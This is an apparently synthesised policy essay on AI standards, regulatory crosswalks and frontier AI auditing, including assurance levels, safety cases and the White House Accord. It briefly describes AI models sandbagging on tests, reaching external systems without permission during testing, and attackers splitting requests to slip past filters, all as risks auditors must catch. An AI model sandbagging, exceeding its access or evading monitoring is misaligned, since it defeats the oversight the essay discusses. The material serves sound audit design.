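Management-system standards have an advantage when products change often. A test result describes one version of a tool and may be obsolete after the next update, whereas the company's practices last longer. An auditor can also find out things that no product test would reveal, such as whether anybody reads the complaints, but it is a mistake to treat the certificate as evidence about the tool.

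The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. European standard writers drafted a separate standard for this, prEN 18286, although ISO/IEC 42001 looked like the obvious model. They did so because the Act is about harm that a product does to people's health, safety and rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation manage risk in light of its own objectives. *EU AI Act ↔ ISO 42001 mapping* (2026), an unsigned guide for practitioners, recommends building one management system for both the Act and ISO/IEC 42001 and following the stricter clause wherever they overlap. That should save paperwork, but it doesn't help where they don't overlap, and the guide treats Articles 8 to 15 of the Act as additional duties.

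### How a voluntary standard gains force

The most direct way to give a standard legal force is to cite it in a statute. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) notes that this turns a voluntary document into a legal requirement. If the statute cites a specific edition, it becomes outdated when the standards committee revises the standard, but citing whichever edition is current lets an unelected committee change the law.

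The European Union uses a less direct method. Its laws state broad requirements, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical detail. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The document then becomes a harmonised standard that carries a presumption of conformity, which means that a company that follows it is taken to comply with the requirements it covers. A company may choose another method, but it has to prove that its method meets the requirements. The standard is therefore voluntary in law, though in practice a small supplier with no legal department will follow it.

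Participants in a closed-door discussion in April 2026 described this as a codified handoff between regulation and standards (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026, *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*). Other jurisdictions do something similar less formally.

Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models can rely on the EU's Code of Practice only until a harmonised standard exists. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can follow the Code or show in other ways that they comply. The Commission has recognised the Code as an adequate means of demonstrating compliance with Articles 53 and 55, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Know About the EU AI Code of Practice*. However, the Code doesn't carry the presumption of conformity.

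Governments can also give a standard force by refusing to buy anything that doesn't meet it. Purchasing terms bind only the government's suppliers, but other buyers often adopt the requirements of a large enough customer, and a ministry can change its terms without new legislation.

Britain is not yet at the stage of choosing among these methods for frontier AI. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI proposes to work out with developers good practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and adds that it is not seeking to mandate requirements. It would have been hard for AISI to propose more, because it depends on the same developers for access to their models.

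### Europe's late standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the AI Act's standards by the end of April 2025, but the committees missed the deadline. The schedule was optimistic because it allowed less than two years, and much of the measurement science for AI did not yet exist. An ISO standard takes about three years on average because national bodies comment and vote on successive drafts.

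In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the main standards by the last quarter of 2026. These allowed a draft that did well in its public enquiry to skip the separate final vote. The quality management standard, prEN 18286, went out to public enquiry that month, ahead of the others. A finished standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the Official Journal.

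The delay in writing standards led to a change in the law. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, so suppliers would have had to comply before the standards explaining how to do so were ready. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission first proposed starting the duties only after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. The adopted amendment makes those dates fixed, which postpones the duties by sixteen months for uses on the Act's high-risk list.

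Fixed dates are better than an open-ended trigger, since under the original proposal anyone who wanted a later start had a reason to slow the committees down. But the rules will now apply on those dates even if the standards are not ready. As a fallback, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate, and these carry the same presumption of conformity. The Commission could probably write them faster, but it would have less of the technical knowledge that it went to the standards bodies for.

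### Crosswalks, and one row worked through

A company that sells in several countries has to read a great deal to find out which of its existing evidence will satisfy each set of rules. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) piloted a way to sort more than 950 AI governance documents by the risks, actors and sectors they cover, in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, has proposed a "stack" that arranges policy instruments by how abstract they are. Tanner and colleagues report that the stack grew from eight layers to fifteen between 2020 and 2025.

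A crosswalk compares frameworks requirement by requirement. In January 2023 NIST published one that matched its risk management framework to the OECD's AI recommendation, two American policy documents and the then-proposed EU AI Act. Legislators changed the Act before adopting it, so anyone using the crosswalk today has to check each entry for the Act against the final law. Tanner and colleagues describe a discussion whose participants wanted crosswalks continually updated because the field can change within a week.

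The following row compares the EU Code of Practice with the NAAIMES guidance on external validity, which means that results from test conditions carry over to the real world.

| Requirement | EU Code of Practice | NAAIMES guidance |
|---|---|---|
| External validity | Model evaluations must demonstrate it | The test should reflect conditions of use as far as is practical |

Both documents use the same term for the same scientific concern, and a developer could use much of the same evidence for both, such as a record of how it chose the test questions and why they resemble real tasks.

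The guidance lacks most of what makes the Code's requirement effective. Developers that have signed the Code rely on it to show that they meet a legal duty, while the guidance is voluntary. The Code's requirement applies to model evaluations in general, but the guidance covers only automated tests, in which software grades the answers. It excludes tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether a model makes people more capable of doing harm. A multiple-choice virology test could comply fully with the guidance and still reveal little about whether a novice with the model could culture a virus, which is what a European regulator would want to know.

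The match is also one-sided, because evidence good enough for the Code would probably satisfy the guidance on this point, but the reverse doesn't hold. A table with a tick in each column would hide that, so a useful crosswalk would record how strong each match is and in which direction it runs. Neither entry contains a pass mark. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* offers developers practices that "may promote" validity and reproducibility, which is about as strong a claim as the science supports.

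### Mutual recognition

Regulators do not have to act on a crosswalk, however good it is. Under mutual recognition, they are required, or at least expected, to accept each other's accreditation or each other's certificates and test results.

In much of the world, national accreditation bodies already assess one another and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent, so a Canadian buyer can rely on a certifier accredited in Britain. This helps AI companies mainly with management-system certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, since there are still few product standards to certify against. The agreements are between accreditors, so a regulator can still insist on its own test.

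Regulators usually accept foreign tests only under a treaty. Under the EU's AI Act, a testing body outside the EU may carry out conformity assessments if the EU has an agreement with its country and the body meets equivalent requirements. A British laboratory could then approve a triage tool for French hospitals, but only under an agreement that covered AI. Recognition can also be one-way: since leaving the EU, Britain has continued to accept many products that carry the European CE mark, but the EU doesn't accept British approvals. Britain's policy spares manufacturers a second test and leaves British laboratories with less work.

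The participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion identified common vocabularies, benchmarks and conformity assessment procedures as the basis for mutual recognition. Singapore has been developing some of these. Its AI assurance sandbox, a trial scheme, pairs companies with outside testers to examine specific problems such as discrimination in hiring, and strong demand led the government to add an accreditation programme for the testers. Accreditation would at least give foreign regulators a reason to recognise the testers' results, which they could hardly do if nobody had assessed the testers' competence.

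### Common reporting through the Hiroshima framework

Companies can also answer one set of questions for everybody. The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October, as CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* recounts. Since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run a voluntary framework in which organisations report how they identify and manage risks, and it publishes their reports.

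Nobody grades the reports. Inside Privacy's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* notes that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification of compliance with the code. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first round of reports and found that the documentation process was useful both inside and outside companies. That is plausible, since someone preparing a report has to ask the engineers what they do. But the framework doesn't require strong practices, so a company that honestly reports weak ones fully meets its terms.

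The OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, with a shorter form meant to bring in small and medium-sized organisations. It covers companies that build applications or deploy AI as well as those that train models. The range of participants is already wide. CAIDP's list includes reports from Telus, a Canadian telecommunications company, and Fayston Preparatory School, and a regulator would probably learn little by comparing the two.

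In June 2026 the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared the new version's questions with the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice (Ségerie and Salter, 2026, *Bridging frameworks*). It found that 80% of the questions refer to matters the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those align strongly or partly with the rules, which is about 46% of all the questions. The overlap is substantial, as Ségerie and Salter say, but more than half of the questions have either no European counterpart or only a weak one.

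Most of the saved work also comes from reusing EU evidence for the OECD. A company can use evidence it prepared for the Act in a Hiroshima report, but it cannot use a Hiroshima report as a defence against a European regulator. The OECD framework adds public disclosure, since anyone can read a Hiroshima report, while much of what companies prepare under the Act goes to regulators and customers.

### Shared test methods

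NAAIMES aims to have governments run the same tests in the same way, so that their results are easier to compare. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and, as AISI puts it, "re-focused its work" on the science of evaluation. The ten members may find it easier to agree on measurement than on policy.

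Members have run joint tests since the beginning. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1. In 2025 a larger group ran common tests, first in several languages and then on AI agents. Joint tests are useful partly because two laboratories can get different scores from the same model and can find out why only by comparing their methods.

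After workshops in San Diego in late 2025, the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions, announced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Fuller guidance followed in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. Its most useful advice is about what to keep constant when comparing models. The network recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and graders. However, a test of maximum ability may need a different prompt for each model, because evaluators learn little about what a model can do from a prompt that works badly on it. Evaluators should record every change they make and its effect. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a high score reflects a more capable model or more effort by the tester.

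The guidance also warns that automation can distort what evaluators measure, because they come to favour questions that software can mark. It recommends checking automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample. Another danger is contamination, in which a model scores higher than it should because the test questions were in its training data.

NIST is trying to address contamination with its new AI Technology Evaluation platform, which grades models on data that NIST supplies and others don't have, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Private test data makes scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's AI safety institute, discusses this conflict. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises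 the Canadian position as maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, except for details, such as biological or hacking datasets, that could help an attacker or leak into training.

The network's guidance leaves out most of the tests that matter for catastrophic risk, including tests of agents, although AISI lists agents as the next subject. American drafts are filling some of the gaps. NIST's AI 800-2, on which the network built its guidance, covers automated benchmarks for agents as well as language models. On 24 November 2026 CAISSI released a draft on measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task compared with, say, an internet search. Comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) are open until 22 February. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a separate draft that names and defines attacks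 on AI agents and defences against them, so that later standards can use the same terms.

None of these documents is binding, which is partly why they appear so quickly. An agency can draft one, take comments for ninety days and revise it without a vote of national delegations. Formal standards bodies could then adopt the parts that work in practice. That order seems better than Europe's, where the legal deadline was set first and the committees had to work out how to measure compliance while writing the standard.

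### Four older attempts

In a study for CEIMIA, a Montreal AI centre, Faveri and colleagues looked for lessons in four older fields: nanomaterials, European environmental data, telecommunications and the internet. They chose these because they differ in period, sector and outcome. For each, they examined why the need arose, what the political and commercial climate was, who intervened, and what happened next. They acknowledge that the cases are European and North American, that their account compresses 150 years of telecommunications history, and that other researchers might read the same events differently. Four hand-picked cases can suggest how things go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

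The nanomaterials case is the closest to AI. In 2011 the European Commission recommended defining a nanomaterial as a material in which at least half of the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. Several EU laws depended on this classification, but nobody had a validated method for counting the particles. Different instruments gave different results, and laboratories classified identical materials differently.

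NanoDefine, a research project with 29 partners in 11 countries, fixed this problem between 2013 and 2018. It assessed more than 40 measurement techniques, wrote 23 standard procedures, and built a software tool that helps laboratories choose a technique and classify a material. The tool could accept new methods and remained usable after the definition was revised in 2022. The fix worked, but it came years after the rule. Frontier AI laws risk the same mistake when they require a developer to act once a model gives "significant" help to an attacker, because two competent laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether it has reached that threshold.

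The EU's 2007 INSPIRE directive required governments to publish environmental map data in common formats. Until then, even the countries that share the Danube recorded water quality in incompatible ways. Only Belgium wrote the directive into national law by the 2009 deadline, and the other 26 member states faced infringement proceedings. By 2023, users could access more than 95% of the required datasets through a single portal, and Germany, France and the Netherlands could jointly model floods on the Rhine.

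Access was easier to achieve than quality. The Commission's 2022 evaluation found that 35% of the datasets on rivers and lakes were out of date, and mismatched coordinate systems disrupted a fifth of cross-border analyses. The technical guidelines, unlike the law, were not binding, so Sweden converted everything while Greece kept one system for Brussels and another for its own use. The formats were also designed for static maps, and the Netherlands had to build costly connectors before it could use live air-quality sensors. A national database of AI incidents could have the same problem if the law fixes its fields before anyone knows what incidents involving AI agents look like.

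In the early 1860s, clerks had to transcribe and resend telegrams at borders because neighbouring countries used different equipment and codes. Twenty countries agreed on common rules in Paris in 1865, and within a decade direct lines joined Europe's main economic centres. Faveri and colleagues attribute this success to shared commercial interest and to the standards being voluntary, which avoided disputes between governments over sovereignty.

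The agreement offered no protection if trust collapsed. Britain cut Germany's undersea cables in August 1914 and in 1917 intercepted the Zimmermann telegram, a secret German message sent over cables under British control. Almost a century later, Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence exploited the openness of the internet. Engineers responded with "zero-trust" designs, which continually verify every user and device and assume that any part of the network may be compromised. Shared methods for testing AI also depend on trust, because an institute needs access to a model to use them. AISI experienced a milder breakdown of trust in autumn 2026, when it lost early access to American models at Washington's request.

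The internet's protocols spread without a treaty. In the 1980s TCP/IP, developed with American military money, competed with OSI, a more formal model from ISO that France and other European countries favoured. The US Defense Department began adopting TCP/IP as a standard in 1980, and the National Science Foundation chose it for its research network in 1985. Faveri and colleagues conclude that government adoption and purchasing helped TCP/IP win, "merits aside". The protocols still connect the world's networks, but governments disagree about what should travel over them, and many now block content at their borders.

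### Who writes the standards

A common complaint is that large firms capture the process. A firm that shapes a standard can write its existing practice into it and leave its rivals to pay for the change. Committee work takes years, and a large company can spare engineers for it when a charity or a start-up can't. Some participants in a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues said that ISO is relatively inaccessible to civil society and small organisations. They also worried that the EU's AI standards might become the global default even though outsiders have little influence over them, and that fast-moving private standards for AI agents remain opaque.

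Industry also funds some of the research on this subject. Google's philanthropic arm funded the study by Faveri and colleagues, and SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, funded the one by Chin and colleagues. Both teams favour more interoperability, which suits companies that sell across borders. The funding doesn't make them wrong, and Faveri and colleagues are frank about the failures they found.

Defenders reply that small firms gain most from a good standard, because they can follow it instead of hiring lawyers to defend a method of their own. Opening the committees further would help, but it can also stall their work. The historian Andrew Russell, whom Faveri and colleagues cite, argues that openness was OSI's "noblest aim, and fatal flaw", because it let participants delay the work and fight unresolvable conflicts. Paying for civil society to attend, with firm deadlines for everyone, might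 broaden participation while limiting delay. The pass mark needs more protection than the rest of the document, because a company gains more from a lenient limit than from any choice of method. There is a good case for letting a regulator that answers to a legislature set the pass mark.

### Keeping up with the technology

INSPIRE's problem with live sensors would be worse in AI, where several generations of models can appear during three years of drafting. Standards writers usually handle this by specifying the result and leaving the technique open. A limit on under-triage applies to a tool whatever kind of model it contains, while a rule about how to train the model could be obsolete before it is published.

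This works for the limit but less well for the test. Once most models score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer separates them, and NAAIMES advises evaluators of frontier models to watch for this. Questions also leak into training data. Someone therefore has to be funded to keep writing new ones after the committee finishes its work. NanoDefine's tool lasted because its designers expected the methods and the definition to change. An AI standard could do the same by keeping its requirements in a document that is rarely revised and its test material in one that is updated often, with a named laboratory responsible for the test material.

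### Where countries should differ

Some differences between national rules are deliberate, and a common standard could erase them. Chin and colleagues observe that even "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definitions, so two governments can agree to the same text and mean different things by it. Negotiators who need everyone's agreement may also settle on whatever the least demanding country will accept. Tanner and colleagues report a disagreement over whether technical standards should include human rights requirements. One participant argued that standards gain acceptance across borders because they are not political instruments. Others replied that the people who write standards must still consider human rights, constitutional commitments and international law.

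One participant suggested keeping "interoperability" for systems that exchange data, and asking only for "compatibility" between laws, so that different rules can coexist. In practice, this could mean that countries use the same test but each sets its own pass mark, based on the risk it considers acceptable. For example, France and Britain could both accept the same laboratory's measurement of under-triage, while France allowed a rate of up to 1% and Britain up to 2%.

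The division is imperfect, because defining what a test should measure involves value judgments. A test based on deaths gives no weight to a patient who is in severe pain but no danger, while a test based on nurses' urgency grades does. Two countries that disagree about how long that patient should wait need different tests, and the laboratory can't resolve their disagreement.

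## How an AI system or developer is assured

A standard with a pass mark still needs someone to apply it. A laboratory with a few thousand patient records can do much of the checking for a triage tool. A frontier developer is harder to check because it runs many versions of its models, changes them often and keeps most of the relevant facts confidential. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give a detailed plan for checking one in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Many of them work for organisations that assess or insure AI and could gain from a bigger market for audits, but they say bluntly that a short audit can establish little.

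### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The developer says its filters will stop attackers from using the model to break into company networks, and hires an outside assessor to check this claim.

The assessor and the developer first agree on the scope of the assessment. At this stage the assessor sees little more than the developer's own list of systems. The list will include the public product but may omit an internal version that has no filters and can run code on the company's own machines. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness". A good result for the public product can be accurate and still mislead anyone who reads it as a result for the whole company. Similarly, a security assessment that covers only the public interface may miss a poorly guarded server from which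 a thief could copy the model's weights (its trained parameters) and then run the model without any filters.

Next, the assessor needs a claim exact enough to test. "Our model is safe" is too vague. "Skilled testers with 200 hours can't get a working attack out of the released version" is much easier to test, but the developer gains by narrowing the claim until it is almost certain to hold. A criminal group could spend far more than 200 hours, so a customer might learn little even if the claim were true.

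The assessor should also decide before testing starts what would count as a failure. Otherwise, an assessor who got the model to produce half of an attack could decide afterwards that half doesn't count. Brundage and colleagues suggest registering the test plan in advance, as scientists often do. The criteria for failure can come from the developer's safety policy, the law or industry practice, but frontier AI has no detailed criteria that the whole field accepts.

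The developer then has to give the assessor access. With black-box access, the assessor can send prompts and read the answers, much as a customer would. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the scores the model gives to each possible next word, and white-box access includes the weights. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could see only what ordinary users could. An assessor who can't switch off the filters can't tell whether the model itself is harmless or the filters are blocking its harmful answers.

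Developers have reason to be cautious about giving auditors access, since an auditor could leak trade secrets. Auditors also have to keep their test questions out of the next model's training data. Secure computing environments can protect both sides. Anthropic and AISI have tried one from OpenMined, which builds privacy software, but so far only on small systems that no customer uses. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do.

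Once access is settled, the assessor gathers evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes three channels: the company's internal systems, its staff and its documents. Here the assessor would attack the model, ask engineers how often the filters fail, and read the incident log, which may record failures that nobody mentioned.

Evidence can mislead in several ways. Unskilled testers may miss an ability that a skilled attacker would bring out. A model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The version under test may have stricter filters than the one customers get. Even an accurate result for one part of a system may not hold for the whole. For example, a model that refuses to plan an attack in one chat may still help an attacker who splits the plan across several.

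The assessor then has to reach an overall judgment. The developer usually sees a draft so that it can correct factual errors, which is fair but also gives it a chance to pressure the assessor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, considers a developer that disputes or tries to narrow a finding about a serious vulnerability. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in high standards for assessors, but the problem is real. Brundage and colleagues propose putting the developer's objections and the auditor's answers on record.

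The auditor's report should give the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of confidence, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommended fixes. Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, the company's board receives the full version. The company may publish a summary, and the auditor attests that it is fair.

Most assessments of frontier models have ended with a report, whose findings can go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and to expire when those conditions change. They propose reviewing a company's governance once or twice a year, responding to each major release or incident as it happens, and monitoring the model's behaviour automatically. Desai describes a new commercial scheme that retests AI agents every quarter.

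There is no agreement on how large a change to an AI system should cancel a finding. Few findings would last a month if every adjustment to a filter cancelled them, but if only a new model did, a developer could weaken the filters and keep its favourable report.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power write them. In AI, the developer would normally write the case and the assessor would look for flaws in it.

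For the model above, the main claim might be that releasing it won't noticeably increase the number of successful break-ins. The developer could support this with four smaller claims:

- The filters block nearly all requests for help with an attack.
- Attackers can't get around the filters by splitting up their requests.
- Nobody outside the company can steal the weights.
- Staff will spot misuse and cut it off within a day.

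Each supporting claim needs its own evidence, such as test results to show that the filters work and a server inspection to show that the weights are secure. Setting out the argument this way shows what each piece of evidence is for. If the assessor finds that the weights are easy to steal, excellent filter results no longer support the main claim, because a thief would run the model without the filters.

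It also shows how doubts add up. If the four claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. Even that is too optimistic if the developer has left out a danger, and an assessor who checks only the written claims won't notice the omission.

A developer wants its own safety case to succeed, so it may not look hard for gaps. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. They would eventually like a safety case for an entire AI company, covering its models, computing hardware and management, but the method for combining that evidence still has to be worked out.

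### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit supports. The levels apply to the audit, not the developer, so a very thorough AAL-3 audit could find that a company's safety practices are terrible.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Who audits | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
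| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents and key staff | One organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access to key systems; sample logs and computing records; safety cases, release decisions and past incidents; staff across departments | Accredited organisations under a lead auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
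| AAL-3, high | Continuous, over several years | White-box access to all models; detailed logs; internal safety messages; any system or decision the auditor chooses | Several accredited auditors, with an oversight body inspecting their work | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, on the assumption that the company may be cheating | All of the above, plus training data, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

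The costs are loose estimates, and Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to them.

A hypothetical developer with four faults illustrates what each level can rule out. Its model writes working attack code for anyone who asks plainly. A manager released the model without the security review that company policy requires. The company has also secretly trained a stronger model, and someone has altered the logs that would have revealed it.

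An AAL-1 audit should discover that the model writes attack code, because standard tests would reveal it. It would probably miss the skipped review if the paperwork looked complete, since auditors at this level accept most of the company's statements without checking them. They also have little chance of finding an ability that appears only after weeks of skilled prompting. A favourable AAL-1 result therefore means the auditors found no glaring problem in a few weeks of examining one system.

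AAL-2 auditors have a good chance of discovering the skipped review. They compare release checklists with what staff in different departments tell them, and they rerun some of the company's tests to see whether it reported only the flattering results. They also check that the system they are testing is the one in use. But they look at samples, so they could miss a skipped review for a model outside the sample, and they would probably not learn about the secret training run.

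At AAL-3, auditors use compute accounting to look for secret training. They add up the work all the company's chips have done and compare it with the training and other uses the company has declared. If the declared uses account for only 70% of the work, the auditors ask about the rest. The method fails if someone has corrupted the records the auditors rely on.

AAL-4 is also meant to detect the altered logs. Chips would produce cryptographic evidence of what they had run, several teams would check that evidence with separate tools, and employees could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing. These measures could still miss a new method of cheating or hardware that someone tampered with before delivery. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need AAL-4 to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

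They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies, such as those that have had a system within three months of the best during the past year. They recommend research and trials for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

AAL-1 looks like a low minimum for a company whose unreleased models may be its most dangerous, because the audit covers one system and can't establish much about the rest of the company. It is still better than a self-assessment, and a company that has never had an outside audit may need to start there.

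### What auditors have achieved so far

According to Brundage and colleagues, one of the first AAL-1 audits was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR is a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models. Brundage and colleagues also mention an outside review of OpenAI's safety work before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model.

No developer appears to have published a completed AAL-2 audit by early December 2026, although the date by which Brundage and colleagues thought such audits would be possible has passed. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, a think tank that promotes frontier AI auditing, mentions plans for pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*. METR has obtained more information than developers usually publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities,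 their internal use of AI and how they monitor it. But these answers are the companies' own statements, and an AAL-2 auditor would need to check them against direct evidence.

No audit appears to have reached AAL-3 or AAL-4. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The closest plan to AAL-3 is the embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues report that chief executives of frontier AI companies have committed to hosting such assessments.

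They want developers to start now with three subjects: how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intend. Evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. This would resemble AAL-3 in depth and duration, but AAL-3 auditors could also examine anything else they chose.

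### Third-party assurance for other AI systems

A city housing office is unlikely to pay $300,000 to have one tool assessed, and a tool that ranks applicants badly is a greater risk to it than a stolen model. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents an assurance process for such tools, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The paper separates assurance more sharply than most from auditing, which it describes as mainly examining results after release and looking for violations. Assurers, in its terms, also examine how the system was built, can start much earlier, and help to fix the problems they find.

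They set five design requirements. An assessment should:

- examine both how people built the system and what it does;
- cover every stage and everyone involved, including the people the system affects;
- give the assessor clear instructions;
- lead to concrete recommendations;
- have evidence that it is usable and effective.

Their prototype has four parts. A responsibility matrix lists who should do what at each stage, and an interview guide helps the assessor find out whether they did. A maturity matrix compares the system and the work behind it with good practice, and a report template has a structure taken from accounting. At a housing office, for example, the assessor could ask who decided which applicants count as most in need, then check whether the tool's rankings reflect that decision.

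Kim and colleagues tried the process on a tool that labels business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the process is sound, works in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. They also learned that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

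The test was small, and the research team ran both pilots itself, so the pilots don't show whether assessors who hadn't designed the process could use it as well. The six interviews show what experts think of the process, which is weaker evidence than watching them use it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a one-off audit might find similar problems and that they haven't tried to prove better working practices cause better results. They call for larger and longer studies. The prototype is a promising set of working materials, but nobody yet knows whether systems that go through the process harm fewer people.

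### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

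1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and models that enter other people's systems without permission.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
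4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The design is sensible. If the filters in the earlier example stopped working, the monitoring should reveal it. If the monitoring failed too, the internal team should notice. The outside auditor would check both the monitoring and the internal team, and the board committee could overrule a manager who wanted to release the model anyway.

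The accord's weakness is that a company can comply without doing much. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". As Mascellino describes them, the four layers include no deadline for hiring an auditor, no penalty for failing to hire one and no duty to publish the auditor's findings. The board committee could therefore receive a damning report and keep it private.

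Desai points out that the accord also doesn't define what qualifications an outside auditor needs, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the same promise by hiring a small team for three weeks or by inviting in several teams for a year. The auditor might even have helped design the controls it was assessing.

The auditor's contract needs to cover testing and internal use as well as released products, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases in which models reached external systems during testing.

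The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord allows for its measures to become law later. The companies could fill many of the gaps without waiting for Congress by naming their auditors, giving a start date and publishing summaries. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so a company with customers there has a reason to begin early.

### Who checks the checkers

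An incompetent auditor can do more harm than no auditor, because customers and regulators may stop checking for themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

Accreditation is the usual protection against poor assessment, since an accreditor can withdraw it if an assessor's work deteriorates. For frontier AI, it is hard to find standards to examine assessors against. The AI Evaluator Forum has written AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, doesn't allow their payment to depend on the result, and protects their freedom to choose their methods.

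Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several grades and specialisms, because someone who understands computer security may know nothing about biological viruses. They also want an "auditor of auditors" to oversee the programme, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would be a non-profit body that sets standards, subject to final approval by the government, inspects audits, and can revoke an auditor's credentials. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would fund evaluators as well as accredit them, since an auditor who depends on a developer for money has a reason to please it.

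The shortage of experts makes it harder to keep auditors independent. Many people who know enough to audit a frontier developer have worked for one or own shares in one, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Recent employees could do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor. This seems a reasonable compromise for a few years, as long as readers can see who worked on each audit.

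Credentials still don't prove that an auditor finds faults. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Because auditors who agree might all miss the same fault, an oversight body could also give several teams a system with known faults and count how many each team finds.

### Britain's attempt to build a profession

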